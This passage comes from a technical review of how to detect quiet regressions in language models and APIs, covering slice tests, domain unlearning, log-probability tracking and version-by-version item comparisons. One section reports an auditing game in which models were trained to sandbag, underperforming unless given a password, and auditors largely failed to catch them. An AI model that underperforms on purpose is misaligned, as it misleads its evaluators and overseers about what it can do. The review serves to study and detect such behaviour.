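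The formula shrinks a large isolated loss too much because it assumes a bell curve, which makes one extreme slice among 49 unchanged ones seem almost impossible. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink the loss less. A tester can also group slices that are likely to change together, so that a cybersecurity slice is compared with similar slices and not with poetry. The formula assumes that nothing known in advance sets one slice apart, and Gelman and colleagues say that any such knowledge should be included in the model.

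Gelman and colleagues argue against the usual corrections on the grounds that true effects in social science are almost never exactly zero. That seems right for a new model version, since retraining probably changes performance on every slice a little. It is less convincing for a rule that affects only certain requests to an otherwise unchanged service, because the true change in most slices is then exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues accept that controlling false discoveries makes sense in genetics, where a few effects are real and very many are zero. A search for a hidden restriction is closer to that case, so I expect a correction such as max drop to be the safer main test, with a hierarchical model used to estimate the size of the losses.

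### Who draws the slices

All of these methods require test data divided into slices. Most testers use the labels that come with a benchmark, such as subject or language. Because those labels exist before anyone sees the results, they can't be tailored to fit a chance pattern. But the damage may not match these categories. Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification, in which a classifier does well on a disease overall but badly on a subtype that nobody labelled.

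*BehaviorBox* (2025) traces automatic slice finding to Slice Finder, a 2018 tool by Chung and colleagues that searches combinations of recorded features for groups, or slices, with unusually many errors. It works only if someone has recorded the right features. Later methods, reviewed in *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), avoid this limitation by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. Domino, for example, looks for clusters of errors among the embeddings and then matches each cluster to a description in words. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a person confirms whether particular items belong to a suspected slice, and tests it on toxicity classification.

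Most of these tools search for places where one model is often wrong, which may not be where it has got worse. For example, a slice that both versions always fail has a high error rate but no regression. BehaviorBox is closer to a regression detector because it searches for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. A tester could also adapt an ordinary slice finder by scoring each item 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change, then searching for groups with a high average.

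CASPER is built to detect regressions. Muse and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 open-source Python projects, using an agent that writes a patch for each issue. The old version of the agent attempts every issue, and CASPER uses its logs to compute ten measures of behaviour, such as the share of steps spent on testing. An evolutionary search then forms slices of five to 19 issues on which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The new version attempts only one to four issues from each slice, and CASPER uses the results to rank the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them.

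The researchers studied two changes of model and two changes to the agent's instructions:

| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices with more failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

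Three of the four changes raised the overall score, yet each made some slices worse. CASPER ranked the worsened slices higher than a random order did, by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early they appear. This advantage was usually larger when the new version attempted more issues per slice.

However, the counts in the last column are weak evidence of real regressions. Muse and colleagues call a slice regressed if its failure rate rises at all, and they do not test whether the rise could be chance. A slice of ten issues that the old version solved would count as regressed after a single new failure. If each of those issues had a 2% chance of failing on a rerun, about 18% of such slices would count as regressed with no change to the system. Sorting the issues by their old results makes this worse, because a slice with no failures can only stay the same or decline. The ranking results are also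 easier to achieve than they look, since running four issues from a slice of five gives most of that slice's results. CASPER is therefore better suited to deciding what to test next than to proving a loss.

### Damage that cuts across every label

A loss may depend on the length of the input or on a phrase that triggers a classifier, and so affect a few items in every subject. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found a similar error pattern when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in linked tables. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It got 65% of questions wrong when reaching the code from a project took three lookups, but 7.5% when it took one. Labeling the questions by the subject of the tables would not have separated these two groups.

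Suppose a change lowers a model's score by 30 points on 5% of the items in each of 50 subjects. Every subject's score then drops by 1.5 points. With a Bonferroni correction and a 10% flip rate, detecting that drop in a given subject would take about 6,900 items from that subject. The pooled rule would need about 2,750 items in total, provided that gains on other items did not cancel the loss. It would show that the model had got worse, but not on which items.

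To find them, a tester can give each item several labels, such as its length, language, topic and required format. The slices then overlap, so one set of lost answers can make several slices look damaged. In the table experiment, five of the six patterns that Repantis and colleagues confirmed involved long chains of lookups, and they treat these five as one finding. Overlap also affects the max-drop simulation, which assumes separate slices. A tester can correct for this by tossing one coin per flipped item and using the same result in every slice that contains the item.

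Damage may also be confined to a combination of labels, such as long questions in Swahili, and these groups quickly become tiny as labels are added. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a set of 5,000 patients that included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Their method estimates a small group's result from the groups that share one of its labels. It also includes a term for each combination of labels, with a penalty that keeps the term small unless the data support a larger one. The method gave more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for small groups. But if a combination has only six items, the penalty would probably also hide a real loss confined to it.

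These methods cannot find a pattern that depends on a property nobody has recorded. In that case, the tester has to read the lost answers, or cluster them automatically, and guess what they have in common.

### Searching and confirming on separate data

A guess made this way will fit the data that suggested it, so those data cannot test it fairly. Repantis and colleagues measured the problem on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. They split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set and compared error rates across 34 properties. In the discovery set, questions on texts dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, but the difference was five points in the holdout set. The discovery p-value was 0.008 before correction and 0.28 after a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for all 34 properties.

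The JANUS procedure starts from a list of properties fixed before anyone looks at the errors. It shuffles each property's yes/no labels among the discovery questions to see how large a difference chance can produce, and sets a threshold from the results. Any property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on the holdout set. In simulations based on LongBench v2 with no real patterns, JANUS selected at least one property 23% of the time in discovery, but only 8.5% of the time after the holdout check. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check had a lower rate, 1.4%, so the holdout data seem more valuable than the shuffled labels.

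Splitting a small test leaves little statistical power. In simulations with 150 to 160 questions, JANUS had an 80% chance of confirming a pattern only when the error rates of the two groups differed by about 36 or 37 percentage points. It confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. These simulations compared two groups of questions answered by one model, and a paired comparison of two model versions would usually need fewer questions. Still, a search that confirms nothing on a few hundred questions is weak evidence against moderate losses.

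A tester who can write or buy new items can save money by screening all the slices first and retesting only those with the largest drops. Suppose again that there are 50 slices, with a five-point loss in one of them and a 10% flip rate. The tester runs 250 items per slice, picks the five slices with the largest drops, and tests each of those on 500 new items at a 1% threshold. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, because the new items played no part in choosing the slices. By the normal approximation, this plan finds the damaged slice a little under 80% of the time with 15,000 items in total, about half as many as the Bonferroni plan needs.

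## Experiments on models altered on purpose

When researchers alter a model themselves, they know what changed and don't have to guess, as they would with a live service. They can therefore measure how often a test detects the change and how often it raises a false alarm. The compression experiments described earlier worked this way, but compression slightly damages almost everything a model does. Machine unlearning, which makes a trained model lose a chosen body of knowledge, is a better way to test whether one domain can fail while general scores stay stable.

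### Removing one domain

Much of the work on unlearning aims to stop models from helping people make weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that test knowledge closely related to weapons development. With four options per question, a model that guesses scores about 25%. They then used a fine-tuning method called CUT to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two open models. CUT adjusts the weights to minimise

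L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget measures how far the model's internal activations on hazardous text are from those of a simulated novice. L_retain measures how far its activations on Wikipedia text have moved from the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term. To simulate a novice, Li and colleagues told the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and used the difference between the resulting activations.

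The researchers trained the models on research papers and code repositories, not on the test questions. Accuracy fell to a similar level on 122 other biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, so the models had lost more than the answers to one test.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, made a cleaner cut. Their method, NSRU, first runs the original model on harmless text and finds the directions in which its hidden states (the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer) mostly lie. It then changes selected weight matrices by

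ΔW = sBAP

where s is a fixed scale, A and B are small matrices that training sets, and P is a projection that removes the harmless directions from whatever enters the layer. If an input lies entirely in those directions, P turns it into zero and the change has no direct effect on it. Training also teaches the model to give a prepared safe reply to each hazardous question instead of its original answer.

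The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, on the removed domain and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. CUT removed both domains from the same copy of each model, so each model's MMLU figures are the same for both domains.

| Model and method | Domain removed | Accuracy on that domain | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B, CUT | Biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
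| Zephyr 7B, CUT | Cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, CUT | Biology | 76.3% → 30.9% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| Yi 34B, CUT | Cybersecurity | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, NSRU | Biology | 63.6% → 27.3% | 57.7% → 56.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, NSRU | Cybersecurity | 44.7% → 27.7% | 57.7% → 57.5% |

At least in small open models, accuracy can fall sharply in one domain while the overall score barely changes. In the last row, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.23 points before rounding. By the sample-size formula above, with a 10% flip rate, a paired test would need about 117,000 questions to detect a drop that small, and MMLU has 14,042. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell by 17 points, which a paired test could detect with about 100 of those questions, even if nearly half of the answers flipped.

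CUT was less precise. It left Zephyr's accuracy on college biology and college computer science mostly intact but sharply reduced its accuracy on virology and computer security, two of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It also lowered Yi's overall MMLU score by 3.9 points, a drop large enough to matter. NSRU lowered average accuracy on the subjects closest to the removed domain by one point for biology and three points for cybersecurity.

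Ju and colleagues' comparison with older methods is less convincing than the results for their own method. In their tests, RMU, a close relative of CUT from the same project, reduced Zephyr's MMLU accuracy to 23%, which is below chance. Li and colleagues had kept the same model at 57% with CUT. Several of the older methods also have identical scores to four decimal places, as would happen if the damaged models picked the same letter every time. Different settings might have made the comparison fairer.

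### How far the damage spreads

Unlearning methods do not usually remove a domain cleanly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 of them on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It divided the test data into the target domain, neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and everything else. On Llama-3.1 8B, three methods changed almost nothing. Four others reduced accuracy on the target to about the level of guessing but also badly damaged the model's general performance.

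The remaining five methods barely changed the model's ability to predict general text, but they lowered its accuracy on neighbouring subjects to varying degrees. RMU reduced accuracy on the target subject by 48% of its original value and on the neighbouring subjects by 28%. An adaptive version of RMU reduced them by 54% and 49%. A tester who compared only the target subject with general knowledge would miss the damage to neighbouring subjects.

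Spillover can make an unknown loss easier to find. If someone removes a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, a tester with no questions on that topic may still see a drop in ordinary virology. This supports the earlier suggestion to group slices that are likely to change together. Spillover would help little against NSRU, since a drop of one to three points on a few neighbouring subjects is hard to detect.

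These methods may suppress knowledge more than they erase it. When Ataee and Triantafillou briefly retrained the RMU model on the removed material, its accuracy on the target rose by 27 points. The low scores under NSRU could likewise reflect the model's new tendency to give safe replies. The distinction matters for preventing misuse, but a customer who needs a correct answer is equally badly off either way.

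Developers can also train a model in a way that lets them remove its knowledge of a domain later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add small modules to every layer of a network, one for each chosen domain. Text about virology always trains the virology module but trains the shared parameters only half the time, so much of what the network learns about virology ends up in the module. Switching the module off then removes most of that knowledge. The researchers, several of whom work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, say they want to give trusted users abilities that others don't get.

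Each model is scored against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a domain means that the model predicts that domain's text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small experiment on children's stories, a model scored 0.94 on general stories, 0.99 on a topic whose module was on, and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. Later experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's, and the gap on removed domains widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

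Raising a module's weight from zero to one gradually restored performance in its domain and left general performance unchanged. A developer could therefore weaken a domain without removing it, which would be harder to notice. However, Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly, and their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also warn that separating skills cleanly may be impossible when a restricted skill overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

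### Comparing samples of text

Someone who uses a model through an API can inspect only its replies, not its weights or modules. Because replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, detecting a change requires testing whether two batches of replies come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this. It compares replies from the service with replies from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.

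In their simulations, they asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and kept the first 50 tokens. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

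The test measures how much less replies match across two samples than within the same sample. This difference is close to zero if the service hasn't changed and tends to be larger if it has. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is the address and model name through which a provider serves a model. Eleven of the 31 endpoints returned text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

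A test prompt doesn't need to concern the domain that changed, and another of their experiments helps explain why. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples of code and tested it with the Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight a little, so training on code also changes how a model continues an encyclopaedia article.

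### Log probability tracking

A model's reply contains only the tokens that the software picked, not the probabilities behind them. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities or logprobs. With these numbers, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, can test for a change with a one-letter prompt:

1. Send the letter "x" and request a single token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between five and 20 of them.
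2. Collect ten replies from before the suspected change and ten from after it.
3. If a token appears in some replies' lists but not in another's, give it the lowest log probability on the list that lacks it.
4. Average each token's log probability over the ten earlier replies, and do the same for the ten later ones.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
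6. Mix the 20 replies, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and recompute S. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

Log probabilities vary from request to request for the reasons given earlier, so a single reply from each date is not enough. Averaging reduces this noise, and the shuffles show how large a difference the noise alone can produce.

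To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They took five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. They made each variant by fine-tuning the model in one of two ways for between one and 512 steps, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to all its weights. In the mildest cases, they set about 0.1% of the weights to zero or added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00003. For fine-tuning, they chose real conversations between users and GPT-4 because these resemble what such models already produce, which makes the change hard to spot.

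The researchers compared log probability tracking with model equality testing and with a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions from MMLU. For each method, they ran 1,000 comparisons of every original model with itself and 1,000 of every variant with its original. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher value to an altered model than to an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

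| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for monitoring one endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They appear to assume that the monitor sends each prompt once an hour, because running a full test every hour would, based on the token counts, make all three costs about 20 times higher. If each prompt is sent once an hour, collecting ten replies to a prompt after a change takes ten hours.

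Log probability tracking costs far less, but its advantage in AUC over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap widely. It does better on the smallest changes, reliably detecting a model that had lost 0.1% of its weights, while the algebra questions needed a loss of about 6% and model equality testing needed a loss of half. Model equality testing does much worse here than in the tests by Gao and colleagues, probably because many TinyChange variants are far subtler than a compressed or watermarked model.

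For the algebra result, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so a gain counted as much as a loss. The AUC of 0.878 therefore measures how well 100 questions reveal any change in accuracy, not specifically a regression.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The resulting changes are tiny. After one training step on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA had, and after 256 steps, 250 times as far. This weakness is worrying because LoRA is a common way to adapt a model, and NSRU uses a form of it to remove a domain.

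### Tracking live services

Because each request costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million replies. At each hour, they compared the previous 24 replies with the next 24. They reported a change only if S was at least 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

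They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. They watched all the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so an endpoint changed a little less than once a year on average. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI's endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years, where the average rate would have produced about six. Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

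Nobody has confirmed what caused these 37 events. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The threshold was strict, so probably few of the events were noise, but smaller changes went unreported.

At least one alarm probably reflected a trivial change. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. The method also depends on providers returning log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did.

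### Detection without log probabilities

To cover the other endpoints, much the same team looked for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. The idea is simplest with two leading tokens. If their raw scores differ by Δ and the temperature is τ, the software picks the first with probability

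p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

Suppose τ is 0.01. If the two tokens are tied, p is 50%, and a change to the model that shifts the gap by 0.02 raises p to 88%. If the first token already leads by 1, p is practically 100% before and after the same shift, so no realistic number of samples would reveal it. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights falls to zero when one token leads, but grows without limit for almost any such change when two or more tokens are tied for the lead.

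Exact ties are fairly common because computer arithmetic has limited precision; they would otherwise be extremely rare. To find some, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. A later check samples five of these prompts three times each and measures how far the frequencies of the answers have moved. After even a small change to the model, it usually gives only one of the tied answers.

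On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, reached only 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. On models changed by a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the new method had an AUC of 0.87. Log probability tracking did somewhat better overall, so it is preferable where providers allow it.

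The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how long they searched and whether they included models that reason before answering. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has a known cause. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model on January 29.

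*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a fixed set of prompts for any model. Each check sends 800 requests, each for a few tokens. The system turns the replies into embeddings and compares them with those from an earlier check, much as model equality testing compares strings of tokens. It combines the evidence from successive checks, so a small but lasting shift can eventually trigger an alarm.

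The researchers tested the monitor by altering models on their own server while it ran hourly. It detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and an 8-bit copy at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These results are encouraging, but they can't be compared with those of the other methods because the researchers report only one example of each kind of change and no false alarm rate.

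In live monitoring of the open model Kimi K2, nearly every check of the provider DeepInfra in November 2025 raised an alarm, while checks of the developer's own endpoint raised none. An alarm about another provider, Parasail, was due to a change of hardware supplier, which the company confirmed it had made after a machine failed.

### What a change alarm leaves open

Neither of the two confirmed causes is evidence of a loss. The model may have answered equally well on Parasail's new hardware, and Together AI's customers probably got a better model for most purposes. All of these methods measure the distance between two distributions, which doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. An improvement in a model's Swahili and a decline in its knowledge of tax law could produce the same value. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this limit of log probability tracking and suggest using the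 method as a cheap alarm that triggers fuller tests.

That plan works only if the monitor detects the change, and it may not detect selective degradation. If a conditional intervention targeted cybersecurity questions, its classifier would not flag the monitor's prompt, the letter "x", so the usual model would reply with the usual probabilities. More frequent checks would not help, because the change never affects that prompt. None of these experiments included such an intervention, but the conclusion follows from how the tests work.

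Changes to the weights can be narrow too. NSRU restricts its changes to directions that harmless text rarely uses, and it makes them with LoRA, which was the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect for every method in TinyChange. TinyChange contains no unlearned models, so its AUCs do not show how often a one-letter prompt would reveal a missing domain. Gao and colleagues' result with code and Wikipedia gives some reason for optimism about detection, but they used ordinary fine-tuning, which is not designed to preserve a model's behavior on other text.

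A tester can reduce this blind spot by using prompts from the domain that matters. Gao and colleagues designed model equality testing to work with prompts the user chooses. Someone who saved replies to 25 tax-law questions and 25 unrelated questions last month could test each set against today's replies. A clear change in the tax-law replies and none in the others would suggest a change specific to tax law.

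Showing that the answers had got worse would still require a graded test. Gao and colleagues mention that their statistic can compare whether replies pass an automatic check instead of how they are worded, but this discards most of the information and makes changes harder to detect. For a known domain, the paired test described earlier still gives the most direct evidence of a loss.

### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

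In the experiments so far, the altered model gave the best answer it could. A model might also do worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a contest to see whether auditors could detect this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and a second team had to classify each one.

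Two of the five models underperformed on at least one set of test questions unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, meaning they did as well as they could. To qualify as underperforming, a model had to score at least ten points higher with the password, and the difference had to be significant in McNemar's test on 100 questions. The auditors did not know the password. They received the models, the models' test results and a weaker model they knew to be benign.

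A trial game with simpler models came first. The auditors' access increased from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Auditors' time | Access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | Transcripts and prompts | Mostly successful, with one underperforming model missed |
| Final game, phase one | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompts and internal activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
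| Final game, phase two | 80 person-hours | Permission to train the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In phase one, the auditors missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three benign ones. Training helped them find the model they had missed. However, a team that accused all five models would also have got two right.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with methods that use only a model's outputs, which are all that most outside testers can see. Readings of the internal activations were more useful but also raised false alarms. Training a model on a correct answer to just one of the test questions was the most effective technique, and it restored full performance in every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had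 been holding back. Outside testers also often lack permission to train a model.

Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. They started from a single base model, Llama-3.3 70B, and trained the underperformance into it directly. Underperformance that emerged without deliberate training might be easier or harder to detect.

Someone checking for a regression can have a baseline that these auditors lacked. The organisers had the password, which restored the model's full performance, so they could confirm the underperformance with 100 questions and a paired test. A customer who has kept an earlier version's marked answers can similarly use a paired test to detect a drop, though the test can't show whether anyone intended it.

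## Item-by-item comparisons of successive model versions

Developers often keep an old version available for a while after releasing a new one, so anyone can run both on the same items and see which answers changed. The terms for such comparisons come from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old one got right. It calls these new mistakes negative flips, and their share of all items the negative flip rate (b/N in the notation used earlier). Two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but on 10.4% of the test images exactly one of them was right. Replacing either with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no change in average accuracy.

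In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. When a developer updates a model and a customer retrains a small add-on for a task such as summarising, some answers that were right become wrong, even if the customer trains the add-on exactly as before. They also argue that switching from one wrong answer to another can matter, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

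Developers can prevent some of these losses. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one mainly on items the old one had classified correctly, which cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely changed overall accuracy. A related method by Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

### Fifty answers to every question

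Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 500 knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench. They collected 50 answers to each question from each model, which guards against mistaking chance flips between right and wrong for real changes. They gathered all 135,000 answers between 30 July and 13 August 2026, using the same wording and settings for every model.

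The rule counts an item as reliably better or worse only if it meets two conditions. The difference between versions must be significant under Fisher's exact test after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the share of right answers must change by at least 20 percentage points. Fisher's test gives the probability of a split between right and wrong answers at least as uneven as the one observed if both versions were equally likely to succeed. On SuperGPQA, a question that the old version always got right counts as worse if the new version fails it ten times out of 50. A question that the old version got right 25 times out of 50 has to fall to about ten right answers, because scores near the middle vary more by chance.

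| Versions | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
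| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, the newer version did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. The largest score gain, 7.3 points in mathematics, came with losses on six of the 100 problems. Among comparisons where the score rose, the largest share of reliable losses was on IFBench, at 25 of the 300 prompts (8.3%).

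To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each item from two versions, split them at random into two groups of 50, and reran the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no item qualified. This confirms that the procedure works as intended but adds little evidence, because the Benjamini–Hochberg correction already limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed.

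The shuffles also can't distinguish the effect of a new version from the effect of a change in the service. Xu and Wu finished collecting answers from GPT-5.4 before starting on GPT-5.5, and tested Sol last. If OpenAI had adjusted its servers in the meantime, the effect would look like a difference between versions. Running GPT-5.4 again at the end would have tested for this.

The rates in the table are probably higher than on most benchmarks. Xu and Wu first tried 30 items from each of 11 benchmarks, then chose the benchmarks with the largest share of items that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. That share was 43% on SuperGPQA but only 7% on MMLU-Pro. Few items can change when models nearly always get them right or nearly always wrong.

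Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 answers at random for each version, to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable losses. The single answers went from right to wrong in 87 of these cases, stayed the same in 105 and went from wrong to right in ten. They also went from right to wrong in 88 cases where the item had not reliably got worse. A single run can still estimate the average change if there are enough items, but it is unreliable for identifying which items got worse.

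### What the scores by subject show

Xu and Wu split the SuperGPQA results into 13 disciplines. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores fell only in medicine and military science. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Discipline | Items | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Change, 5.4 to 5.5 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 180 | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.9% | +0.6 |
| Engineering | 135 | 66.5% | 70.3% | 70.3% | +3.8 |
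| Medicine | 57 | 71.3% | 68.1% | 74.4% | −3.2 |
| History | 16 | 65.1% | 84.2% | 82.9% | +19.1 |
| Law | 6 | 37.3% | 61.3% | 55.3% | +24.0 |
| Military science | 4 | 54.5% | 27.0% | 43.0% | −27.5 |

The fall in medicine is probably real for those 57 questions. Each model gave 2,850 answers to them, so the standard error of the difference is at most 1.3 points.

It is much less clear that GPT-5.5 is worse at medicine in general, because that inference depends on how much the change varies from question to question. Xu and Wu do not report this variation by discipline, but their totals for the whole benchmark suggest a standard deviation of roughly 17 points. The standard error for 57 questions is then about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.2.

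By the same estimate, detecting a 3.2-point loss 80% of the time would take about 175 medical questions with 50 answers each. With one answer per question, it would take about 570 questions, because 9.4% of the single answers on this benchmark flipped. The single-answer plan needs far fewer answers in total (570 from each model instead of 8,750), so repeating questions makes sense mainly when good questions are scarce or the tester needs to know on which questions performance changed. Both estimates apply to a discipline chosen in advance, not one picked afterward as the worst of 13.

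The 27.5-point fall in military science was too large for one question to cause, so scores fell on at least two of the four questions. But if scores on new military questions were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall 6.25% of the time. The fall in military science is therefore weaker evidence of a loss across its subject than the 3.2-point fall in medicine, and neither is enough to show such a loss.

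Sol reversed the loss in medicine and part of the loss in military science. A customer who moved straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have seen the medicine score on these questions rise by three points.

### Strict and loose marking

The 3.9-point loss on IFBench from GPT-5.5 to Sol almost disappears under loose marking, which adds 6.3 points to GPT-5.4's score, 5.1 to GPT-5.5's and 9.0 to Sol's. The loose scores are about 69.1%, 69.7% and 69.7%, so the 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also shrinks, to about 0.7 points. Most of the change in the average was in exact formatting, not in whether the models could follow the instructions at all.

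However, the loose score is also an average, so it may hide losses on individual items. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict marking, so it is unclear how many of the 40 prompts on which Sol did reliably worse than GPT-5.5 would still count as worse under loose marking. They published all the answers, so someone could find out without querying the models again.

### Losses in physics and law

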